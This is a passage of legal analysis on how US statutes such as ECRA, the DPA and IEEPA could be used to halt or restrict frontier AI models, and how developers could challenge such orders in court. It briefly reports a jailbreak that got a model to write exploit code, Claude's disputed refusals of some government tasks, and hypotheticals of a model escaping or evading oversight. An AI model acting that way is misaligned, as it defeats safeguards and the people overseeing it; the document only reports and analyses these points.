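Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, in which a user essentially told the model to look through a program's code and repair it. According to the company, the weaknesses it had seen were minor and already known. It added that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same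 standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later disclosed that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Every other model the company tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what the jailbreak implied. If weaker models could produce the same code, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that code from attackers. But officials could reasonably have worried that the method, which had worked on a minor task, might be extended to the dangerous abilities Fable 5 shared with Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed none of those abilities. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, so the government got a safety improvement from the dispute.

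A judge would have had trouble settling the matter on the public record, because the government published no technical evidence. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, testimony from the department's own experts would have hurt its case. The developers' lawyers would also have asked why officials acted only against Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter as vindicating his decision to exclude the company.

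### Deemed exports and "is informed" letters

ECRA gives the Commerce Department power over three kinds of item: physical goods, software and technology. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The department's detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations.

An export includes sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. An engineer in San Francisco who shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague at the next desk has exported it to Canada. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

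The department normally announces new controls in public regulations, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public rulemaking. Officials have used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* in Just Security. Those letters usually concerned particular customers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person.

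### The legal grounds and the missing process

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is the part of ECRA on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls and lists a letter to one person as an example, so Congress plainly expected some controls to take this form.

However, section 4817(b)(1) applies to technology that the government has identified under section 4817(a), which requires an interagency process with a public comment period. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later testified that the "is informed" letter had gone through no interagency review and needed none, because such letters do not require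 the sign-offs that licence applications do.

Kessler's answer describes how the department generally handles letters, but does not address the condition in section 4817. A government lawyer could argue that an interim control is useful only if it can take effect before the public process, since a foreign spy service will not wait for the comment period to close. The developers would reply that "interim" refers to the gap between identifying a technology and finishing the regulations for it. Their reading fits the text better. ECRA exempts export decisions from most of the APA, including its usual comment procedures, but that exemption does not remove a comment period that ECRA itself requires.

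The second ground was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or end user. It does not require a prior finding that the technology is emerging. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials some factual basis for finding such a risk. But the regulation covers specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person regardless of country.

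Neither ground easily supports the whole letter. Section 4817 could justify worldwide controls, but only after a process that the department seems to have skipped. The military-intelligence rule does not require that process, but it would better support a letter about users in the listed countries. The department might also have relied on ECRA's general provision for notifying individuals that they need a licence, but that provision applies only if the activity is an export.

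### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When someone in Toronto asks a model on an American server a question, the model's weights stay on the server and only the question and answer cross the border. The government's case depended on treating at least one of three parts of this exchange as an export.

The weights are the easiest to fit into export law. Anyone who holds them can run the model, so sending them abroad is much like sending any other software or technical data. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* put the weights of certain advanced models on the control list for the first time. The Trump administration never enforced that rule and formally removed the listing in November 2026. The department could still control a particular company's weights, because an "is informed" letter can cover items that are not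 on the list. But a control on weights would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them.

The second candidate is the models' answers. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could be technology if it contains information someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. On this theory, a working attack tool that Fable 5 wrote for a customer in Moscow would be an export, unlike harmless answers such as recipes. The theory is sensible, but Lutnick's letter controlled the models and did not mention particular answers. To justify blocking harmless answers too, the department would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate them from attack tools.

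In practice, the letter restricted access to the running model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls it a considerable stretch to treat such access as a release of technology. A user sees no weights, source code or description of how the model works. When BIS revised its definition of release in 2016, it explained that merely seeing an item briefly may not count as a release and that potential access to technology does not.

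The department might answer that a determined user can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes do this, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. If laborious reconstruction doesn't count as a release there, it is hard to see why it should for a chatbot. Even if distillation did count, it would justify limits on users who send millions of questions, but not on those who send a few.

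The developers' best evidence is probably the department's past guidance. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 concluding that remote use of software or computing power is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. Companies relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. This interpretation was in place when Congress passed ECRA in 2018. The government first took its new position in a letter to one company. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would not have to accept either reading, but *Skidmore* respect favors a reading that an agency has held consistently.

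### Congress's attempt to cover remote access

Congress was already working to close the gap. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would add remote access to the activities ECRA covers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, where the commerce secretary finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

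The House debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), mostly concerned Chinese companies that rent American chips they are not allowed to buy. Representative Michael Lawler, the sponsor, said existing controls on physical items "do not apply to remote access." Representative Michael Baumgartner feared that foreign customers would use rented chips to train, among other things, "systems that evade human oversight."

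Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill in December 2025, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that on 25 June advocates were still urging Congress to pass the legislation. It appears not to have become law since, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS needs more authority before it can control remote access, and Rozenshtein makes a similar point. The inference is reasonable, but a court would not give it much weight on its own. What House members believed in 2026 is weak evidence of what a different Congress meant in 2018, and lawmakers also pass bills to remove doubt about existing law. The Senate sponsors said only that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access, according to the Office of Sen.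 McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). If a court applied the major questions doctrine, however, that statement would hurt the government, because the doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress and even supporters of the power concede that the text does not explicitly grant it.

In November 2026 the department limited some remote access without the bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centers that will rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of the department's measure of processing power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule controls the chip itself, and shipping a chip overseas is undoubtedly an export. The law firm Wiley's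 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

Developers could cite the November rule against the reasoning behind the June letter. If giving a foreigner remote access to an American product were already an export, the department could have said so and regulated the rental directly. The government could answer that controls on the chip are easier to enforce, particularly when the data center is in Malaysia and its owner is not American.

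### From foreign users to American ones

The department's strongest defense of the letter's domestic effect is that the letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. A company that already checked its users' passports could have kept serving them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that shutting down for everyone may have served a political purpose for Anthropic. Export controls also often harm Americans without regulating domestic activity. For example, a chipmaker that loses its Chinese customers may have to close a factory in Arizona, even though the control does not regulate that factory.

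Anthropic could obey immediately only by withdrawing the product from the American market. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court considered an emission limit's practical effect on coal plants, not just its form. A court might treat an export rule the same way if a developer can follow it only by shutting down. The department's argument would have been stronger if it had given Anthropic two weeks to verify its users, or had limited the letter to accounts in the listed countries. As developers get better at checking nationality, a letter like this one will restrict Americans' use of a model less.

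The letter also affected American companies with foreign developers, and passport checks would not have prevented this. Legion LegalTech, a software company in San Jose, sued in Washington on 23 June because its Canadian developers, who work from Canada, could no longer use Fable 5. The company argued that the letter exceeded ECRA and asked the court to set the letter aside. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

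The episode matters less as legal precedent than as a demonstration of the government's bargaining power. Courts look for a long and accepted practice, and officials have claimed this authority only once, against a company that complied and negotiated. But the letter worked within hours. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the administration's voluntary review process. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without receiving a letter of its own.

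### Training compared with release

Export controls are much better suited to restricting a finished model than to preventing someone from building one, because a developer that has not started training has no weights to send abroad and no answers to sell. The table shows what the department could plausibly control at each stage.

| Stage | What could count as an export | What a developer could still do |
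|---|---|---|
| Before training | Sending chips or training software abroad, or showing controlled source code to foreign staff | Prepare the run in the United States with American staff |
| During training | Sending partly trained weights abroad, or releasing weights, source code or technical data to foreign staff | Continue the run in the United States with American staff |
| After training, on the developer's servers | Sending the weights abroad, and perhaps giving foreigners dangerous answers or access | Serve American users whose nationality it can verify |
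| After publishing the weights | Very little, because the regulations generally exclude published software and technology | Leave the published copies in circulation |

The staff rule is the department's best way to reach a training run inside the United States. Engineers handle the training code and may inspect the weights during the run. The department could send the developer a letter requiring a licence before any foreign engineers see either. The argument that a customer's access is not a release would not help the developer, because these employees receive the technology itself.

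Such a letter could seriously delay a project that depended on foreign researchers. It would not stop the remaining staff from continuing, and a developer with enough American engineers could reorganize its teams and resume quickly. Rozenshtein warns that the letter might also remove some of the people needed to fix a dangerous model. That would undermine an order meant to reduce danger. Lutnick seems to have recognized the problem, since his letter of 26 June let Anthropic's foreign employees work with Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 was still under export controls.

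ECRA could also make a halt under the DPA harder to evade. If officials used the DPA to close a data center in Texas, the developer might try to resume the training run in Norway. Sending the partly trained weights there would clearly be an export, and officials could use an "is informed" letter to require a licence for it. The same letter could cover a run spread across American and foreign data centers.

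One part of ECRA, which the government might cite as a more direct power over training, covers some activities of Americans even when nothing crosses a border. Those activities must relate to specific nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, certain foreign nuclear projects, or foreign military, security or intelligence services. Training a model that might someday help with a weapon is very different from working on a specific one. The list also suggests that Congress named the subjects when it wanted ECRA to reach beyond exports.

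### The two orders under ECRA

An "is informed" letter suits the form of the narrow order, because the agency could write to three companies on the day of an incident and set a 90-day limit. But the agency could not lawfully use the letters to order American employees to stop training models in the United States. It could use them to stop the companies from moving the runs abroad or giving foreign staff access to the code and weights, and the actual delay would depend on how much each run needed those staff.

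The evidence would have to support the legal ground the agency chose. If Chinese intelligence officers had tried to steal one developer's weights, the military-intelligence rule would fit that company well. To apply the rule to the other two developers, officials would need a reason to think they were also at risk, such as a shared security flaw or contractor. If a model had escaped because of an engineer's mistake, with no foreign intelligence service involved, the rule would hardly apply to any of them.

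ECRA would support only the foreign parts of the broad order. The department could restrict exports of the chips, code and weights that developers use to pursue superintelligence until further notice, as the June letter did. Those controls might slow projects overseas considerably. But ECRA would not authorize a ban on Americans training a model in their own country, and a court would probably find that such a ban raises a major question and that an export statute does not clearly authorize it.

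## Who could sue, and which orders courts can review

A halt that goes beyond what its statute allows stays in force until a court rules against it or the government withdraws it. To get a ruling, a challenger needs a personal stake in the dispute and a law that lets the court review the decision. AI developers could easily show a stake. Whether a court could review the decision depends on who signed the order and which statute it relies on, so even a halt with a weak legal basis can be hard to challenge.

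### Who has standing

To sue, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a personal stake in the case. The plaintiff must show that it has suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant caused the injury, and that a ruling would probably relieve it. A developer that receives a halt order easily has standing, because it has to stop work and a judge could let it continue.

If a developer decides not to sue, for example because it wants government contracts, its suppliers or customers might. A cloud company that receives its own order to cut off a developer has standing for the same reason the developer does. A chipmaker would have to show that the halt costs it sales. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge federal approval of California rules that pushed carmakers toward electric vehicles. The rules did not regulate fuel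 producers, but fewer gasoline cars plainly meant lower fuel sales. A nationwide ban on superintelligence training would probably reduce chip orders too, but a 90-day stop to three runs might not, since the developers already have the chips.

Customers have a good claim if they lose a model they already use, as Legion LegalTech did in June 2026. A company that only hoped to buy the next model has a weaker claim, because nobody knows whether the interrupted run would have produced a better product, or when. A prepaid contract with a delivery date would strengthen that claim.

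A state cannot sue the federal government merely to protect its residents from a federal policy, so it needs an injury of its own. Missouri had standing in *Biden v. Nebraska* because a student loan servicer that the state had created would have lost about $44 million a year in fees. A state university that lost access to a model it used for research could make a similar claim. Lost tax revenue is a weaker basis for standing, since almost every federal policy affects state revenue.

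### Why the president is a difficult defendant

The APA lets people challenge "final agency action", but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the act. Congress had not expressly applied the APA to the president, and the Court would not presume that it meant to. Massachusetts had sued after losing a House seat because of how the commerce secretary counted federal employees overseas. The secretary's census report was not reviewable under the APA either, because the president could still change it before sending the final figures to Congress.

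The same reasoning could protect a halt. If the Commerce Department only advised the president that a training run was dangerous, and the president then signed the order himself, the advice would not be final and the order would not be agency action, so the developer could not challenge either under the APA.

A developer might try to avoid the APA by arguing that a president who exceeds a statute also violates the Constitution. The main obstacle is the Supreme Court's *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), which concerned the closure of a naval shipyard. The challengers said that officials had used improper criteria and held closed meetings before recommending which bases to close, and that President George H.W. Bush had broken the law by accepting a flawed list. The Court held that exceeding a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. It distinguished *Youngstown*, where Truman's lawyers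 had claimed no statutory authority for the steel seizure and the only dispute was about the president's constitutional powers.

*Dalton* gives presidents a reason to cite a statute, even one that offers weak support for the order. A president who cites an old statute and misreads it can argue that the dispute is only about the statute, while one who cites no statute faces a constitutional challenge like the one the steel companies brought.

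Courts have not settled how much *Dalton* protects the president. The base closure law did not limit the president's reasons for accepting or rejecting the list, and the Court assumed for the sake of argument that judges could review some claims that a president had violated a statute. Jacobi and Monast argue in *Unlawful but Unreviewable* that the decision should not apply where Congress gave the president only limited discretion. They criticize three D.C. Circuit panels that read it more broadly in August and September 2025, in cases about frozen foreign aid, the attempted closure of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and canceled climate grants. The panels rejected constitutional claims on the ground that they were really claims that the executive had exceeded its statutory powers.

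The full D.C. Circuit has since vacated two of those rulings. JD Supra's *D.C. Circuit Grants Rehearing En Banc in NTEU v. CFPB* describes its order in the consumer bureau case, and a brief by Public Citizen (2026) lists the climate grant ruling as vacated. The full court issued its own decision in the grant case on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia Law School (2026). *Dalton* is still a serious obstacle. A California judge relied on it later that month to reject one of Anthropic's claims against Trump's ban on its products.

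Jacobi and Monast's narrower reading fits the older cases better. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit reviewed an order by President Bill Clinton that kept agencies from contracting with employers who permanently replaced strikers. Business groups sued the labor secretary and won because the order conflicted with federal labor law. In the 2026 tariff case, the Supreme Court likewise decided whether Trump had exceeded his authority under IEEPA.

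### Ultra vires review after NRC v. Texas

Where the APA is unavailable, a developer can ask for ultra vires review, in which a court can stop an official who acts outside any legal authority. This rarely works, as the Supreme Court's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) shows. The commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. The state and a local landowner argued that the commission had no power to issue the license. Congress had allowed only parties to the licensing proceeding to seek review, and neither was a party, so they called their challenge an ultra vires claim.

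Six justices rejected it. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a challenger must show that the agency acted entirely outside its powers and "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute, not just that it misread the law. Ultra vires review is also unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate route to court or has limited challenges to a single route. Quoting an earlier court, Kavanaugh added that such claims rarely succeed.

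The Supreme Court's model of a successful claim is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). The National Labor Relations Board had put professional and other employees in one bargaining unit, although its statute expressly forbade doing so without a vote by the professionals.

Many of the best arguments against a halt would fail this test. Suppose a president signed an order under the DPA forbidding a developer to use its own data center. The developers' reading of "allocate" seems better than the government's, and under *Loper Bright* that would be enough to win an APA case. It probably would not be enough in an ultra vires case, because nothing in the Act expressly forbids the president to order a facility kept idle.

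A challenge would meet the test more easily if the president had violated a specific prohibition. Under section 101(b) of the DPA, the president's powers "shall not be used" to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without the required findings. IEEPA expressly withholds the power to regulate exports of informational materials. ECRA has no comparable prohibition concerning training in the United States.

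Developers could also argue that the strict test protects only agencies, since *NRC v. Texas* involved an agency. They could point to the tariff case, where the six justices in the majority interpreted IEEPA without asking whether Trump had violated a specific prohibition. The government would answer that the importers had a specialized trade court with its own grant of jurisdiction, and that challengers of an AI halt would have no such court.

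### Suing the agency that carries out the order

Most presidential orders need an agency to carry them out, which gives challengers an easier defendant than the president. For example, a letter from the commerce secretary stopping a training run is final agency action if it concludes the department's decision-making and has legal consequences.

Anthropic's California case shows how this works. In a Truth Social post on 27 February 2026, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic sued the agencies rather than Trump, arguing among other things that his directive had no basis in any statute or the Constitution. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), citing *Dalton*.

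Lin nevertheless ruled against nine agencies that had carried out the ban, including the Treasury and the Departments of War, State and Energy. Section 558(b) of the APA forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue an order without legal authority. The agencies called their actions "internal IT housekeeping", but Lin held that they had carried out an unconstitutional punishment. Trump did not have to be a party to the case, because plaintiffs can sue the officials who carry out a president's order, as the steel companies did.

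Five other agencies, including the Commerce Department, won on the section 558 claim because Anthropic had not shown that their steps to comply were final. A developer that sued the morning after a president announced a halt might lose for the same reason. Waiting for the agency's letter would usually be safer, even if it delayed the suit by a few days.

### What each statute allows

A challenger's options depend heavily on which of the three old statutes the agency cites.

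| Statute | Effect on the APA | Main route to court | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | Exempts regulations from the APA's procedural sections but leaves its judicial review sections in force (50 U.S.C. 4559) | An ordinary APA suit against the agency | Broad discretion over what is "necessary or appropriate" |
| IEEPA | No general exemption | An APA suit against the agency, as in the TikTok and Tornado Cash cases | Deference to the president's findings, and evidence that the developer may not see |
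| ECRA | Removes both the main procedural sections and the judicial review sections (50 U.S.C. 4821) | Constitutional claims, or an ultra vires claim | A mistaken reading of the statute is not enough |

The DPA's exemption frees the government from the APA's rulemaking procedures, though the DPA has its own comment requirement for regulations, which officials can waive in urgent cases. The exemption does not mention sections 701 to 706 of the APA, which allow people to sue and set the rules for how judges review agency actions. A developer could therefore ask a court to decide what "allocate" means and whether the agency had evidence for its order.

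ECRA excludes those sections by number. It also excludes section 558, so the claim that succeeded against the nine agencies would not work against an export control letter. A court could not set the letter aside under the APA for lack of evidence or for skipping the public comment period in section 4817. Legion LegalTech would have had to overcome this bar if the Commerce Department had not withdrawn its June letter.

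The closest precedent, *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), is discouraging for developers. A Chinese textile company challenged export restrictions that the department had imposed over forced labor, arguing that ECRA did not allow export controls for that reason. The company could not use the APA, so it brought an ultra vires claim, which the D.C. Circuit held would probably fail.

Courts could probably still hear constitutional claims against an export letter, since they do not assume that Congress has barred such claims unless it says so very clearly. A developer could argue that officials were punishing its speech, or that they had denied it a fair chance to respond. It could also violate the letter and dispute its legality when prosecuted, but few executives would risk up to 20 years in prison to do so. An agency that wanted to avoid judicial review would therefore have good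 reason to choose ECRA, although ECRA gives it no power to stop American employees from training a model in the United States.

### The two rulings on Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes on 3 March 2026. CCIA explains that Anthropic could challenge the designation made under 10 U.S.C. 3252 in an ordinary trial court, but only the D.C. Circuit could hear a challenge to the one made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The company filed both cases on 9 March.

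In early rulings, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, acted without first giving it a chance to respond, and exceeded its authority under section 3252. The government's only explanation was a four-page memorandum, written after Hegseth had publicly announced the decision. The explanation also changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March, a senior official warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation, but a week later he mentioned only the risk from future updates.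 Lin found that Anthropic lacked the access to the deployed model that it would need to interfere.

Four weeks after her ruling, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, who had sat on all three panels that broadened *Dalton* in 2025, wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the supply-chain act or the Constitution.

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system. The other statute covers "any person" and includes the word "manipulate", which the D.C. Circuit read as requiring no bad motive. Lin also had more to review, including Hegseth's ban on defense contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. She found that no statute authorized the ban.

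The courts also disagreed about Claude's past refusals to do certain government tasks. The D.C. Circuit majority treated such refusals as evidence of risk. Lin found that in one incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had quickly helped fix the problem. The statutes' wording cannot fully explain the courts' disagreement, because both also considered whether the government had violated the Constitution. Lin looked closely at how officials had reached their decision, while the D.C. Circuit gave more weight to their judgment about national security.

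Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit. The objection is reasonable when the government is a customer, but a developer under a halt might not supply the government at all.

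Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending when Morse wrote about it on 20 November.

Officials planning a halt could likewise use two statutes, with a Defense Production Act order to stop a training run and an Export Control Reform Act letter to bar the developer from moving it abroad. The developer could defeat the order under the Administrative Procedure Act and still have almost no way to challenge the letter.

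### When the government only asks

A court also has little to review when a developer stops because officials asked it to. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework covering the most capable new models. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

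OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 26 June, it offered the model only to a small group of partners, after telling officials which partners were taking part. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

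The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this is licensing in practice. OpenAI limited its release two weeks after the Anthropic letter, so it had reason to fear the same treatment. Even before that letter, Heath (2026) warned in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order depended on broad executive discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

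The government's answer is that OpenAI was free to refuse, because the order says it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That is legally true, but a company might reasonably have doubted that it could refuse in practice. The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and access to the courts.

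Suing over a request would be difficult. The request has no legal consequences, so it is probably not final agency action. The developer has agreed to it and may not want to challenge it. A customer could sue instead, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court dismissed a case about government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused their injuries. Customers waiting for GPT-5.6 would have had better evidence, since OpenAI said publicly why it had limited the release. But the restriction ended in less than two weeks, before a court was likely to rule.

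Informal pressure can be unlawful. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban books, but the Supreme Court ruled for the publishers because the notices amounted to threats. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone else's speech. Both rulings rest on the First Amendment, so they would help more against a request to withdraw a chatbot than against a request to delay a training run.

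### Getting the two orders before a judge

Many companies could sue over the broad order, because it would hurt every leading developer and probably chipmakers and cloud companies too. Finding an agency action to challenge would be harder. The president could write the ban so that it took effect when he signed it, and the developers would then have to seek ultra vires review by suing the officials responsible for enforcing it. Their best claim would be that he had controlled the general distribution of chips without making the findings that section 101(b) of the DPA requires. But a ban on superintelligence training is hard to enforce without further rules on which training runs it covers. Once an agency set those rules in a binding regulation or letter, developers could usually challenge them under the APA.

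The narrow order comes from an agency, so *Franklin* and *Dalton* would not shield it from review. If the agency relied on the DPA or IEEPA, any of the three developers could bring an ordinary APA case as soon as the order arrived. If the agency relied on ECRA, even a developer that had no incident could not use the APA to argue that the agency lacked evidence against it.

The agency could also avoid issuing an order by asking the three companies to pause for 90 days. If two agreed and the third refused, the agency would have to leave the third alone or send it a binding order. The third company could sue over that order, and if it had criticized the agency in public, it could use Lin's ruling to argue that the order was retaliation.

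## What a court could order after Trump v. CASA

A developer that convinces a judge that a halt is unlawful still needs an order that stops officials from enforcing it. Until June 2025, the judge could issue a universal injunction, which bars the government from enforcing a policy against anyone, including people who did not sue. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that remedy in most cases in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025). If one developer wins now, its rivals may still be subject to the halt unless the judge can use a remedy that the Court did not restrict.

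### What the Court held

The case began with Trump's order of January 2025 denying citizenship to some children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. Judges in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington State found the order probably unlawful and issued injunctions barring officials from applying it to anyone. The government asked the Supreme Court only to limit the injunctions to the plaintiffs, not to decide whether the order was lawful. On 27 June 2025, six justices agreed that the injunctions were probably too broad.

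Justice Barrett relied on the Judiciary Act of 1789, which gave federal courts power over "all suits . . . in equity". Equity is the branch of law, inherited from the English Court of Chancery, under which judges order people to do or stop doing something. The Court had held in 1999 that the 1789 act authorizes only remedies that resemble those available in equity at the country's founding. Barrett found that English chancellors generally gave relief only to the parties in the case, and that American courts did the same for more than a century. Some scholars date the first universal injunction to 1963. She cited a study's count of about 127 between then and 2023, more than three-quarters of them under the four most recent presidents.

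An injunction for one plaintiff can still apply throughout the country. If a developer wins in San Francisco, officials must also leave its data center in Texas alone. But a rival in the same position has to bring its own suit, and the government can argue the same point again despite losing the first case.

Barrett did not decide whether the Constitution would prevent Congress from authorizing universal injunctions, whether the APA lets judges cancel an agency's action for everyone, or how far an injunction granted to a state may reach.

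### Complete relief for the plaintiffs

A judge may still give the plaintiffs complete relief, meaning an order that fully cures their own injury, even if other people benefit too. Barrett's example is a neighbor who plays loud music all night. If one person on the street sues, the court can stop the noise for that person only by ordering the neighbor to turn the music down. This helps everyone else on the street, but they cannot enforce the order. By contrast, a pregnant woman who challenged the citizenship order needed protection only for her own child, and protecting other children would not have made her relief more complete.

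Justice Barrett wrote that complete relief is the most a court may give and that a plaintiff is not guaranteed it. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote in a concurrence that relief reaching other people is proper only when it would be "all but impossible" to help the plaintiffs alone.

Sohoni (2026), in *In CASA You Missed It*, reads the principle more generously. She points out that some remedies cannot be divided, such as an injunction against spending money on a border wall or adding a question to the census. Others can be divided in theory but not in practice, and Barrett's reference to the "only feasible option" suggests that practicality counts. She argues that CASA gives judges almost no guidance on how to decide what is feasible. One of her examples, litigation over the immigration protections of Venezuelans, has become less reliable because the Supreme Court has vacated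 a Ninth Circuit decision in that dispute, as Law360 reported in October 2026 in *Justices Vacate 9th Circ. Ruling On Noem's TPS Authority*.

A court can usually limit relief from a halt to the developer that sued. That developer's injury is that it cannot train its model, and an order letting it train cures the injury completely. Letting its rivals train too would not help it and might lose it customers.

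In a few situations, as in the loud music example, an order protecting one plaintiff would also have to help others. If officials had cut the power to a data center, a judge could not restore it for one tenant without helping the other tenants. If a hospital had paid in advance for a model still in training, it could get that model only if the developer finished the run, so an injunction protecting the hospital would have to let the developer work. The government would argue that a refund is enough, and a judge might well agree.

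### A nationwide class

In a class action, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Barrett accepted this remedy because it descends from the bill of peace, an old form of group lawsuit in Chancery. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets four requirements:

1. The class has so many members that they could not practically all join the suit by name.
2. They share a question of law or fact.
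3. The claims of the plaintiffs who sue are typical of the class.
4. Those plaintiffs will protect the other members' interests adequately.

A class seeking an injunction normally relies on Rule 23(b)(2), which also requires the government to have acted on grounds that apply to the class as a whole.

The birthright citizenship litigation shows how effective class actions can be. On 10 July 2025, less than two weeks after CASA, a federal judge in New Hampshire provisionally certified a nationwide class of the affected infants and blocked the citizenship order for all of them. The plaintiffs in the Maryland case also rewrote their complaint as a class action and won a classwide injunction. The New Hampshire case reached the Supreme Court as *Trump v. Barbara*, and on 30 June 2026 the Court held that the order violated the Fourteenth Amendment, so the government could not lawfully apply it to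 anyone.

Certifying a class takes time, so plaintiffs often ask for protection before it happens. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), the Supreme Court said that judges may give temporary relief to a class they have not yet certified, and it blocked the deportation of a group of detainees on that basis. But the Eighth Circuit later suspended an injunction protecting people who observed or protested against immigration operations in Minnesota, calling relief for such a broad uncertified class "just a universal injunction by another name". Justice Alito had warned in *CASA* that careless certification would bring universal injunctions back as class relief.

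Leading AI developers would be poorly suited to a class action. There are few of them, they all have lawyers, and they could join as plaintiffs in one complaint. If the halt followed an incident at one company, that company's case would not be typical of the others'. The developers are also competitors, and some might support the halt. A class action judgment binds every member whether the class wins or loses, and members of a (b)(2) class generally cannot opt out. A developer might therefore prefer to sue alone rather than risk being bound by a loss in a case run by a rival's lawyers.

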